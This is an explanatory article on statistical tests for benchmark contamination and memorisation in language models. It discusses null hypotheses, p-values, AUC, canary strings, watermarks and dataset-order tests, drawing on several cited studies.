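# Testing for memorisation in language models: null baselines, confidence scores and values near chance

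## What memorisation scores measure and what a statistical test adds

A large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a large body of text, much of it from the web. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, many of which are also on the web. Contamination is the presence of test material, or a close variant, in a model's training data. A contaminated model can score well by recalling answers, in which case its score overstates how well it would do on unseen questions.

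Outsiders can seldom search a model's training data to check whether it contains a given text. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, found that none of the top ten models on one public leaderboard in October 2024 had disclosed its training data. Developers rarely publish their own checks either. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, audited 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that 87% came with no contamination analysis. Testers therefore compute a score from the model's behaviour and use it in place of the search. The score is worth very little on its own. Li (2023), in *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity*, wrote that simply computing one popular score on a benchmark "tells us nothing".

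### Trained on, memorised, reproduced

An item is a member of the training data if the training data contains it, so membership depends on what counts as the same item. Fu and colleagues define this with a function b(x, x′), equal to 1 when two texts count as the same and 0 otherwise. An item x is contaminated if some training text x′ gives b(x, x′) = 1. A benchmark is fully contaminated if every item is contaminated and partially contaminated if at least one is. Developers use different criteria. OpenAI looked for shared 50-character strings when it checked GPT-4, and Meta looked for shared runs of eight tokens for Llama 3, according to Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*.

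A model has memorised a training item if it holds information about that specific item and its behaviour shows this in a way that general predictability does not explain. Extraction is a narrower term that means getting the model to reproduce a memorised item in response to a prompt.

A model can train on an item and not memorise it. The cleanest evidence comes from Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, who trained models from scratch and inserted chosen passages, biographies and test questions into the training text, assigning each at random to appear between 0 and 256 times. When they confined the insertions to the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no memorisation of them. Insertions in the last quarter left more behind than insertions spread over the whole run. (Their tests give a lower bound, so "showed no memorisation" is the right phrase; some trace may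 survive that the tests do not pick up.)

A model can also memorise an item and never reproduce it. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability that Llama 3.1 70B gives to each passage of *The Da Vinci Code*, and compared these with its probabilities for a later book by the same author, published after the model's training. Passages covering 68.5% of the older novel had a higher probability than any passage in the newer one, excluding the newer book's quotations of older text. Yet only 12.3% of the older novel would almost certainly appear within 100,000 attempts. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) similarly tested a small model. Of the 1,000 texts its test ranked as most likely to be training data, 713 were training data,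 compared with about 500 expected from guessing. Even the easiest of those 713 to extract would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of appearing once.

A model can reproduce a sequence that was not in its training data. Liu and colleagues collected 50-token sequences that a model completed word for word from the first half, deleted every exact occurrence from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. When a stricter filter also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Near-duplicates in the remaining data explain many of these completions. Others are simple patterns, such as counting, that a competent model can continue without having memorised them. Cooper and colleagues reply that a sequence with a near-duplicate in the training data is, for all practical purposes, a member of it, which seems right. But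 their reply does not cover the predictable sequences, where a correct completion is not evidence of memorisation.

### Five kinds of score

Likelihood scores use the probability that the model assigns to the text itself. Li averaged the negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means the model predicts the text better. Li compared each benchmark's score with the scores for text from the training period and text published after it, matched in source, format and length.

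A completion score measures how often a model can finish an item when given part of it. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and counted how often they produced the rest word for word. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 54.6% of the problems and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8%. On a newly released set of problems, the Qwen model's rate was 0.0%.

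In a recognition quiz, the model must pick out an item's original wording from among close rewordings. *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) offered the original, three versions with synonyms swapped in, and "none of these", for 100 items at a time. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) describes a version with four options, the original and three rewordings, in random order.

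An accuracy gap is a model's accuracy on the benchmark minus its accuracy on reference questions, which are rewritten versions meant to be equally hard but new to the model. *MathConstruct* (2025) reports a gap of 4.0 ± 3.6 points for OpenAI's o1-mini on a benchmark built from olympiad problems. The gap depends on the model using what it has stored. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) recounts an earlier distinction between memorisation, which is storing test examples, and exploitation, which is using them to raise a result. Memorisation can occur without exploitation. Wei and colleagues inserted questions in multiple-choice form, tested them in fill-in-the-blank form, and saw accuracy fall as the number of copies rose.

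The last kind of score measures how similar a model's answers are when it is sampled several times on the same question, on the theory that a memorised answer comes out the same way each time. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) shows that whether this works depends on how the model was trained. After full retraining on test items, a small model's outputs collapsed into near-copies, and the average similarity score was 0.34 for contaminated examples and zero for clean ones. After a lighter kind of training on test items, which adjusts only a few added weights, both contaminated and clean examples scored zero, so the score missed the contamination.

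Researchers often turn these scores into definitions, so that a model has "memorised" whatever scores highly. *TRAP* (2026) describes this practice for membership scores and for extraction, and adds that an extraction rate depends on the prompt, the decoder (the rule for choosing each token) and the number of samples. If one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, at least one of ten attempts will succeed nearly 10% of the time, even though the model is the same. The choice of score matters as much. For Wikipedia passages inserted four times, Wei and colleagues found a clear difference in likelihood but none in exact reproduction, where a difference began to appear only at sixteen copies.

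### One hundred questions, 33 right

Suppose a tester builds a four-option recognition quiz from 100 benchmark items and the model picks the original wording 33 times. Random guessing would get 25 right on average, so the tester needs to know how likely it is to get 33 or more.

The answer needs a null hypothesis, which states how the score arises if the model was not trained on the material. Here, the null hypothesis is that the model cannot tell the original from the rewordings, so each pick is right with probability 1/4, independently of the others. (Shuffling the options prevents a preference for one position from affecting this probability.) The null baseline is the distribution of scores under this hypothesis. For a quiz of 100 questions, it is a binomial distribution with a mean of 100 × 0.25 = 25, the chance level, and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3. A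 score of 33 is therefore 1.8 standard deviations above chance.

The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a score at least as extreme as the one observed. Only high scores are evidence of memorisation, so the tester adds up the probabilities of every score from 33 to 100, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.04. If the tester had decided beforehand to flag any model that scores 33 or more, 0.04 would also be the test's false-positive rate, the share of quizzes not used in training that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold to 32 would raise that rate to about 0.07.

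A model that guesses would reach 33 about one time in 22, so the result is fairly weak evidence against guessing. It does not mean that the model is 96% likely to be contaminated, because the calculation assumes that the model is guessing and ignores how common contamination is. The evidence is weaker still if this model was one of several tested. Among twelve guessing models, the chance that at least one reaches 33 is about 42%. In *MathConstruct*, the gap for o1-mini was significant on its own but not after a correction for the twelve models tested.

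Rejecting the hypothesis that a model is guessing also does not show that training caused its score. A model that has never seen the original can easily rule out a rewording if it contains a clumsy synonym. The prompt can also affect the score. Uppadhyay and colleagues gave models the same 100 items twice, changing only the dataset name in the question, and recognition rates differed by 1 to 23 percentage points depending on the model. A score 8 points above chance is small compared with the largest of these differences.

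Those 8 points are the effect size, which is the size of the difference from the baseline, regardless of how certain it is. If the model knows some items and guesses the rest, 33 right suggests that it knows about 11% of them (8/75), not 33%. The 95% interval for that share is wide, running from zero to about 24%. On a quiz of 1,000 items, a much smaller excess over chance, 2.4 points (274 right), gives the same p-value of about 0.04.

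Power is how often the test flags material the model was trained on, for a given effect size. With a threshold of 33, and a model that knows some items and guesses the others, the power is as follows.

| Items known, out of 100 | Expected score | Probability of 33 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 4% |
| 5 | 28.75 | 19% |
| 10 | 32.5 | 49% |
| 20 | 40 | 98% |

About half the time, this test fails to detect a model that has memorised ten of the items. An unremarkable score is therefore poor grounds for concluding that a model hasn't memorised any. Cooper and colleagues likewise say that failing to clear their method's threshold is not evidence against memorisation.

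### AUC

Many studies score each item and measure how well the scores separate members of the training data from non-members. They usually summarise this with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true-positive rate (the share of members flagged) against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting half. For example, if two members score 0.9 and 0.4 and two non-members score 0.6 and 0.2, the member scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

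The chance level for AUC is 0.5 because a score unrelated to membership is equally likely to rank a member above or below a non-member. With 100 members and 100 non-members, the AUC of such a score has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so a result of 0.55 could easily arise by chance. Even strong tests achieve only modest AUCs on models trained in the ordinary way. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models to calibrate their test, and its AUC stayed below 0.7.

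An AUC far above 0.5 is a reason to check the data for other differences between members and non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.938 on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech. A classifier that used only the acoustic features of the recordings, without using the model, reached 0.998. The 0.5 baseline assumes that membership is the only systematic difference between the two groups, but these groups also sounded different.

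AUC is also an average, so it can hide the cases a tester cares about most. A test that ranks 10% of members above every non-member and does no better than chance on the rest has an AUC of 0.55. A test whose scores for members and non-members form two bell curves slightly apart can have the same AUC, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it finds only about 0.2% of members, while the first test finds 10%. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore urge researchers to report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate.

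### The order of work

The tester should write down the null hypothesis before seeing the score, then work out the baseline that follows from it. Arithmetic was enough for the quiz, but no formula gives the likelihood of a news article under a model that never saw it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that outsiders cannot measure that baseline directly for a commercial model, because they would have to retrain the model without the article. The next step is to estimate how much the score varies. The standard deviation of 4.3 covers the luck of guessing but not what a new prompt or a fresh set of rewordings would change. Only then does it make sense to convert the score into a p-value, or into a contamination confidence, which rescales a p-value to run from 0.5 to 1. The last step is to interpret the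 result together with the effect size and the power of the test.

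## Choosing the null hypothesis

A tester who rejects the null hypothesis of the recognition quiz can conclude that the model is not guessing. But whoever asked for the test probably wanted to know something else, such as whether the developer trained on the benchmark or whether the benchmark result overstates the model's ability. Each of these questions needs its own null hypothesis, and even a very small p-value under one null does not justify rejecting another without further assumptions.

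These null hypotheses are easy to confuse. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) states as its null hypothesis that an item is absent from the training set, which is a claim about how the developer made the model. It then compares the item with other items, by testing how well it fits the distribution of known non-members.

### Four null hypotheses

The most literal null hypothesis, the removal null, is that the developer trained the model without the item being tested. Its baseline is the spread of the item's score across models trained without the item. These scores vary because training involves chance, for example in the order of the data. Rejecting the removal null supports the conclusion most testers want, that the item was in the training data.

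The matched-control null hypothesis is that the item's score comes from the same distribution as the scores of matched controls, which are similar items known to be outside the training data. The tester needs only one model, and the variation comes from the choice of items. Rejecting this null shows that the model predicts the item better than comparable text it wasn't trained on. In a deliberately extreme example, Cooper and colleagues asked a model to repeat passages word for word. It reproduced 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages from after its training cutoff, so the first figure is no evidence of memorisation. Some studies have no such controls. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticises a paper on extracting books from fine-tuned models for this omission, and reports that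 prospective plaintiffs want to cite that paper in court.

Under the exchangeability null, shuffling the items, or the labels attached to them, does not change the distribution of scores. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, built a test of this kind into a training run. They repeated the final 50-billion-token stage of training for a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, and inserted one document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, chosen by coin toss. They then measured how much more probable each document was after this run than after the developer's original run.

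A coin flip decided which document in each pair was inserted, so if insertion has no effect, swapping the labels "inserted" and "held out" within any pair gives an equally likely result. Ten pairs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely labellings, so if the inserted document gained more in all ten, the one-sided p-value would be 1/1,024. The main comparison used 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model. The inserted document gained more in 85.4% of these pairs, which is far beyond chance. This result applies to the collection as a whole. When Banaei and colleagues used the same measurements to pick out individual documents, they caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones at a false-positive rate of 1%.

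An outsider can use the same idea if a benchmark's creators published its questions in an arbitrary order. A model that never saw the file should be no more likely to favour that order than a shuffled one, so if the published order is more probable under the model than all 99 random shuffles, the p-value is 1/100. Rejecting this null suggests that the model was trained on a copy of the file in that order, but does not show that it can recall any answers. The test is also invalid if the creators sorted the questions by topic, because a model may well assign a higher probability to a sorted list even if it never saw the file.

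The last of the four is the no-gap null, that the model does no better on the benchmark than on equivalent new questions. It suits someone who is more interested in whether to trust a leaderboard than in what was in the training data. Rejecting it is evidence that the benchmark overstates accuracy on new questions, provided that the new questions are equally hard. For example, if a model answers 70 of 100 benchmark questions correctly and 58 of 100 rewritten ones, and the two sets are independent samples, the 12-point gap has a standard error of about 6.7 points and the one-sided p-value is about 0.04. But if the rewriting made the questions 5 points harder, only 7 points of the gap remain unexplained, and the p-value rises to about 0.15. The test also misses any memorisation that does not improve the model's accuracy on the benchmark.

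### Why nobody can sample the removal null

Zhang and colleagues consider a writer or publisher who wants to convince a judge that a developer trained on their work. They point out that "the model was not trained on x" is vague. It might cover every conceivable training set without x, and it is unclear whether it covers training sets that contain a near-copy of x. To make the hypothesis precise, they imagine that the developer collects a dataset D that includes x, then tosses a fair coin to decide whether to remove x and train on the remainder, D₀, or leave x in and train on D₁. The null hypothesis is that the model came from D₀.

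The tester then chooses a statistic T(f, x), such as the loss of model f on x (a measure of how badly the model predicts it), and a rejection region S, the set of values that count as evidence of training. The false-positive rate is

FPR = Pr [ T(f, x) ∈ S ], where f is a random model from Train(D₀).

In this formula, the item x is fixed and the model is random. The probability is the share of all training runs on D₀ that would produce a model whose score on x falls in the rejection region.

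To estimate it, the tester would train many models on D₀ and count. Researchers can do this in a laboratory with a small dataset. An outsider testing a production model knows neither D₀ nor the training procedure, and could not afford to train the model repeatedly even knowing both. The outsider has only one model, which may have come from either world.

The obvious substitute, scoring other items known to be outside that one model's training data, can give a badly wrong false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues show this with an invented case, the "bad" model. Suppose that a model trained without x has a loss on x of either 0 or 1, with equal probability, depending on how training happened to go. Its loss on every other item outside its training data is always 1. The test flags an item if the loss is below 0.5, so it would flag x in half of all models trained without it, and the true false-positive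 rate is 1/2. A tester who scores 1,000 other unseen items would flag none of them and estimate the rate as 0. Scoring more items would not change the estimate, because the error varies between models and the tester is using only one.

Real variation between training runs is probably much milder than this. Banaei and colleagues compared two runs of the same recipe with the data in different orders. For documents in neither run, the change in likelihood had a standard deviation about a third as large as the average effect of training on a document once. This is somewhat reassuring, but the result comes from one small model, and outsiders cannot check the equivalent figure for a commercial model.

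### Later articles, neighbouring months and unpublished drafts

Even if training runs hardly varied, the tester would still need controls that resemble x. Testers usually use text published after the model's training cutoff, when the developer is supposed to have stopped collecting data. Zhang and colleagues object that later text differs from earlier text in ways that affect the score. A news article from after the cutoff may refer to events that are absent from the training data, so the model may predict an older article more easily even if neither article was in that data.

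Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, measured how large this effect can be. They fine-tuned a small model on half of a collection of White House press statement titles from the Biden administration. A likelihood score separated those titles from the unused half with an AUC of about 0.6. When they used titles from the second Trump administration as the non-members instead, the AUC rose above 0.95, so most of the apparent success came from differences between the two administrations' titles.

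One remedy is to take targets from just before the cutoff and controls from just after it. Zhang and colleagues discuss a study that did this with arXiv papers from neighbouring months, and simple classifiers could not tell the two groups apart. They accept that this can remove the difference in distribution but see other problems. The method doesn't test text published years earlier. The official cutoff may be inaccurate, and some developers acknowledge using later data, so a few of the "unseen" controls may be members. The test may also have little power. A developer with a February cutoff could have collected its arXiv papers the previous summer, in which case none of the targets are members even though thousands of older papers are. Also, the text that models memorise best has usually been on the web long enough for other sites to copy it.

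Even and colleagues instead keep the mismatched controls and give more weight to those that resemble the members. In the White House experiment, this brought the AUC back to about 0.6, so mismatched controls can sometimes be corrected. However, the correction works only if every kind of member has some counterpart among the non-members. It also corrects an average over many items and does not give the false-positive rate for one particular x.

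Unpublished drafts avoid the problem of dates. If a newspaper printed one version of an article and withheld the others, all the versions concern the same events, and only the printed one can be in the model's training data. But the printed version tends to be more polished, and a model might score it higher for that reason. Zhang and colleagues think a more serious difficulty is that publishing a text changes what other people write.

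In their example, J.K. Rowling drew Harry Potter's name at random from a list and could just as easily have drawn "Leo Osborne", and a developer removes every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model will still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the same text with "Leo Osborne" in place of "Harry Potter", because it was trained on encyclopaedia entries, reviews and fan sites about Harry Potter. The test therefore rejects the null hypothesis even though it is true. A fair baseline would need a world in which Rowling published the Leo Osborne books and everybody else wrote about those.

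Banaei and colleagues found a similar effect from related text in a real training run. About 90% of the text they inserted came from arXiv. The arXiv papers they held out of training still gained 0.0421 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability). Inserting a paper added a further 0.0232. A tester who compared the two models without checking held-out arXiv papers would have attributed the whole gain to membership, although most of it did not depend on membership.

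### A false-positive rate over items

Cooper and colleagues do not name this argument, but their work contains a reply to it. In their view, a claim of memorisation is always relative to a stated baseline of predictability, and the baseline they use is matched text that the model never saw. If the item under test is a non-member drawn in the same way as these controls, its score is equally likely to take any rank among theirs. A threshold set high enough in the ranking therefore caps the false-positive rate. With 5,000 controls and a threshold at the fifth-highest control score, the cap is 5/5,001, or about 0.1%. This probability is over the tester's draw of items, with the model held fixed.

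A grid shows how this differs from the removal null. It has a row for every model that training might have produced and a column for every non-member item, and a cell is marked if the test would flag that item under that model. The false-positive rate in the two-world set-up is the fraction of cells marked in one column, whereas the rate that Cooper and colleagues certify is the fraction marked in one row.

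Suppose a test wrongly flags ten of 1,000 items for every model, so its false-positive rate for each model is 1%. If it flags a different ten for each model, picked at random, each item's false-positive rate across models is also 1%. If it flags the same ten every time, perhaps because they are full of stock phrases, the rate for each model is still 1%, but the rate across models is 100% for those ten items and 0% for the other 990. A certified rate of 1% is correct in both cases, but in the second it is badly misleading about those ten items.

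The "bad" model corresponds to a grid in which the column for item x has marks in half its rows and the other columns have none. With 1,000 items, the chance of a false alarm for a randomly drawn item is 1/2 × 1/1,000, or 0.05%. That figure is right if the tester drew the item at random, but when a developer is accused over x in particular, the chance of a false alarm is 1/2.

The rate over items also depends heavily on which items the tester includes. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) tested image classifiers and found that one attack had a false-positive rate of 0.003% over the tester's own dataset. The rate was about 1,800 times higher, roughly 5%, on unseen photographs that resembled the members the attack flagged most confidently. They compare this with DNA evidence, where analysts calculate the chance of a random match within the relevant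 population. The size of the effect may not carry over to language models, but the problem does. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that if an item comes from too different a distribution, the certified rate is not the rate for items like it.

The certified rate is the chance of a false alarm among comparable items, whereas Zhang and colleagues wanted the chance of a false alarm about this item, so it does not answer the original argument. But they do not always require averaging over models. They accept a rate over items if the creator picked x at random from a set of alternatives before publishing it, for instance by adding a random string to an article. The creator might still pick the one string on which the model behaves oddly, but this would happen no more often than the calculated rate. They object to treating x as a random draw when nobody drew it, so the dispute is about whether careful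 matching can replace random choice.

Even and colleagues make the same point in causal terms, defining memorisation as the effect that including an item in training has on its score. An item was either included or not, so nobody observes both scores and the data cannot identify the effect for that item, but researchers can estimate average effects. Retraining with items included at random resembles a randomised trial, whereas testing a finished model resembles an observational study, where the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the analysis adjusts for other differences between included and excluded items.

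Good matching can partly answer the Harry Potter objection. Cooper and colleagues compare *The Hunger Games* with a 2025 prequel by the same author, so a model's general familiarity with the setting should raise the scores of both books. Matching won't remove the whole effect, because people have been discussing the older book's plot online since 2008. Some items have no match, such as the Sherlock Holmes stories, because Arthur Conan Doyle is dead and can't write a new one to serve as a control. Cooper and colleagues also certify no false-positive rate for a single book, because overlapping passages from one control book are not independent random draws. This is a problem for court cases, where an author would typically bring a single book.

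Even researchers who can retrain must make an assumption to use the removal null, namely that the model under test is one more draw from the same family as their retrained models. Cooper and colleagues note that differences in hardware can undermine this. Zhang and colleagues themselves rely on a baseline of predictability when they accept long verbatim reproduction as proof of training. They argue that its false-positive rate is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations, but concede that the number of plausible continuations is hard to work out. Running the same prompts on comparable unseen text is a sensible way to check that this number is large enough.

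Someone testing a benchmark usually has an easier task than an author testing one book. The benchmark tester has hundreds of questions and doesn't need to prove anything about any one of them, so they can reasonably report a rate over items if they can defend the match between the benchmark and the controls. A judge deciding about one article needs the removal null, but no outsider can supply the baseline for that null when the model is commercial.

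| Null hypothesis | Source of randomness | Main assumption | What rejecting it permits one to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal: the developer trained the model without this item | Training runs | The tester can train comparable models on the same data minus the item | This item was in the training data |
| Matched-control: the item's score is one more draw from the scores of matched non-members | The draw of items, with the model fixed | Item and controls differ only in whether the model trained on them | The model finds the item more predictable than comparable unseen text; if the match is good, it has memorised the item |
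| Exchangeability: shuffling the order or labels makes no difference to the scores | Coin tosses or random shuffles | The order or labels were arbitrary to begin with | Training on the collection, in that order or with those labels, affected the model; which items it memorised remains open |
| No-gap: the model does no better on the benchmark than on equivalent new questions | The sample of questions and luck in answering them | The new questions are equally hard | The benchmark overstates the model's accuracy on new questions |

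## Chance levels fixed by random choice or symmetry

If the tested text was drawn at random from a known set, or if the data has a symmetry such as an arbitrary order, the tester can find the chance level by counting. This requires no retraining and no knowledge of how the model was trained.

### Random strings and watermarks

Zhang and colleagues imagine a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit identifier to every article it posts. To test a model later, the publisher computes the model's loss on an article's true identifier and on the other numbers it might have drawn, then ranks them from lowest loss to highest. A true identifier near the top of the ranking suggests that the model trained on it.

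A short lemma bounds the false-positive rate. Suppose the publisher draws x uniformly from a finite set X, and the draw has no influence on how the developer trains the model f. Let the rank of a string be the number of strings in X, itself included, on which f has a loss no higher than its loss on that string. Then

Pr [ rank of x ≤ k ] ≤ k / |X|.

The proof first treats the model f as fixed. At most k strings can have a rank of k or better, because among any k + 1 strings, the one with the highest loss has at least k + 1 strings at or below its own loss, so its rank is at least k + 1. Since x is drawn uniformly and independently of f, it is one of the strings with rank k or better with probability at most k/|X|. This bound is the same for every f, so it also holds on average over all the models that training might have produced.

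There are 10⁹ nine-digit identifiers. If the true one ranks first, the p-value is one in a billion, and if it ranks 1,000th, the p-value is one in a million. Scoring them all takes a lot of compute, but a random sample of alternatives is enough. With 9,999 alternatives, the p-value is (1 + the number that score at least as well as the true identifier) / 10,000, so it can't fall below 0.0001. Ties have to count against the publisher, because otherwise a model with the same loss on every number would always rank the true identifier joint first.

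The bound still holds for the "bad" model because it already includes the chance of drawing an identifier on which the model has an unusually low loss.

Both assumptions can fail. An identifier that encodes the date or the section of the newspaper isn't a uniform draw. And if other sites copy the article along with its identifier, the model can learn the identifier even after the developer removes the original. A rejection would still show that the model trained on some text carrying the identifier, which may be all the publisher wants to know. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a random-looking string in the page's code, where a crawler will collect it but few people will read or repeat it. None of this helps with text that is already public. The lemma also doesn't address the test's power, because a model may not memorise a string that appeared only once in its training data.

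A watermark spreads the random choice through the whole text. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, a random key divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the writer's software uses green tokens more often. A model trained on enough of this text starts to do the same. In their example, a passage contains 28 green tokens, while ordinary writing would have about nine. The probability of 28 occurring by chance is 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. They report that such traces are detectable even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked.

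In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), a benchmark's creators publish one watermarked rewording of each question, keep other rewordings private, and later compare the model's likelihoods for the published and private versions. The p-value fell below 0.001 when most of the questions had leaked, and the test still detected the leak when only 40% had. The p-value has the same standing as the lemma's only if the creators choose at random which rewording to publish. If they publish the best-written one, the comparison has the same problem as the one with the newspaper's drafts.

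### The order of a dataset

Most benchmarks are already public and contain no random string, but many list their examples in an arbitrary order. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) used this in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* to build a test of the null hypothesis that the examples are exchangeable.

The basic version computes the log-probability of the whole dataset in its published order and in m random shuffles. The p-value is

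p = (1 + number of shuffles with a higher log-probability than the published order) / (m + 1).

The ranking lemma applies here too, with orders in place of identifiers. If 3 of 99 shuffles score higher than the published order, p = 4/100. The test can take a lot of compute, because each shuffle requires running the model over the entire dataset, and 99 shuffles can never give a p-value below 0.01. The published order must also score higher than nearly every shuffle, and a model may assign higher probability to some shuffles for unrelated reasons, such as duplicate questions appearing side by side.

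Oren and colleagues therefore prefer a sharded version, which asks only that the published order do better than average:

1. Cut the dataset into r consecutive blocks, or shards.
2. For each shard, take the log-probability of its examples in the published order and subtract the average over random shuffles of the same examples.
3. Run a one-sided t-test of whether the mean of these r differences is above zero.

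Suppose there are 50 shards, with a mean difference of 1 nat and a standard deviation of 3.5 nats. The standard error is 3.5/√50, or about 0.5, so the mean is about two standard errors above zero and p is about 0.02. The p-value can now be arbitrarily small, but it is no longer exact. It relies on the t-test's approximation and on the examples being independent draws from one distribution, a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

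To check the test's power, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, most with about 1,000 examples. They shuffled each set before inserting it, which guaranteed exchangeability.

| Test set | Copies in the training data | Basic p-value | Sharded p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1 | 0.099 | 0.156 |
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.485 | 0.478 |
| OpenBookQA | 1 | 0.544 | 0.462 |
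| MNLI | 10 | 0.009 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| TruthfulQA | 10 | 0.009 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Five others | 10 to 100 | 0.009 | effectively zero |

The basic test detected every set with ten or more copies, but its p-values could go no lower than the minimum set by the number of shuffles. Matching the sharded result for MNLI would have taken roughly 10¹¹ shuffles. Neither version detected any set that appeared only once. In a second experiment with one to seven copies, some sets were detected at two copies, and detection became reliable at about four.

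Oren and colleagues then tested four public models on seven benchmarks and found one small p-value, 0.001, for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. If all the models were clean, 28 tests would have about a 3% chance of producing at least one p-value that small. They call the result borderline significant and advise caution, which seems fair.

#### When the order carries information

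Sorting by topic can cause a false alarm, and so can numbering the questions, because any competent model assigns question 8 a higher probability when it follows question 7. A question that begins "In the passage above" is more predictable after the passage than before it. Near-duplicates placed next to each other have a similar effect.

Oren and colleagues checked each dataset for such features and also ran the test on BioMedLM, which could not have seen the benchmarks because it was trained only on biomedical papers. The test gave no significant result on any of the seven benchmarks. This is useful but not conclusive, since a stronger general-purpose model might detect an ordering that BioMedLM misses.

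They had more trouble with MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. The test flagged 14 of the 57 files for BioMedLM or for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, so they excluded those files and combined the p-values for the remaining 43. The combined p-value was 0.014 for LLaMA2-7B and 0.011 for Mistral-7B. They treat these numbers as heuristic evidence only, because the filter is rough and the p-values they combined may not be independent. They also urge benchmark creators to shuffle their datasets before release and to say so, so that later testers know the order is random.

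#### Known contamination that the test missed

Later work suggests that the order test can have very little power even against heavy contamination. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, trained two open models on the test questions of three benchmarks, using a separate copy for each benchmark, until the six resulting models scored between 92% and 98%. The order test detected contamination in the two models trained on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, with p-values below 10⁻⁶. It missed the other four, whose p-values ranged from 0.14 to 0.61, including one that answered 98% of MMLU correctly (p = 0.34).

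The most likely explanation is that these models learned the questions but not their order. The test works only if the training data presented neighbouring questions together, in their published order, but training pipelines often shuffle examples. Golchin and Surdeanu criticise the test for assuming that the training data keeps the order found on the web.

Yao and colleagues also trained 42 models on translations of the same benchmarks. The test flagged one of them, with p = 0.003, and they count this as a detection. But if all 42 models were clean, about two p-values would still fall below 0.05, and the chance of at least one as low as 0.003 would be about 12%, so the result is weak evidence that the test can find translated copies. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) ran the sharded test on 14 models and four benchmarks and treated any p-value below 0.05 as a sign of contamination.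 If every model were clean, this rule would still flag about three of the 56 combinations.

### The order of the answer options

The four options of a multiple-choice question can appear in 4! = 24 orders. If the question's creator arranged them arbitrarily, a model that never saw the question should assign the highest probability to the published order one time in 24, or 4.2%. In *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024) flag a question whenever the published order is the most probable. Unlike the order test, their test produces a result for each question and doesn't depend on the order in which the questions appeared during training.

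They tried it on 1,000 MMLU questions after training LLaMA2-7B on 500 of them, and did the same with Qwen2-7B and CMMLU, a Chinese benchmark. After one pass over the data, the test detected 62% of the trained MMLU questions and 26% of the CMMLU ones. After ten passes, it detected 97% of the MMLU questions and 100% of the CMMLU ones.

Ni and colleagues don't report false-positive rates, but the rates can be calculated from their precision and recall. For LLaMA2 after one pass, a recall of 0.62 means 310 correct flags, and a precision of 0.76 means a total of about 408 flags. The other 98 were false positives among the 500 questions held out of this training, a rate of nearly 20%. Across the experiment, the rate was about 5% on CMMLU, close to the nominal 4.2%, but between 15% and 20% on MMLU.

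The excess has at least two possible explanations. Some MMLU options probably have a natural order, such as ascending numbers, to which a model would assign a higher probability without having been trained on the question. Some of the "unseen" questions may also have been in LLaMA2's original training data, and the small p-value from Oren and colleagues is weak evidence of this. Either way, 1/24 is the wrong baseline for judging what this extra training added. A tester who expects four flags in 100 questions and gets 18 would calculate a p-value below one in a million, although LLaMA2 produced flags at roughly the same rate on the held-out half.

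For cases where developers may have shuffled the options before training, Ni and colleagues flag a question if the most probable of the 24 orders is an outlier, whichever order it is. This method no longer relies on symmetry between the orders, so there is no chance level to calculate. After one training pass, it was right only about half the time.

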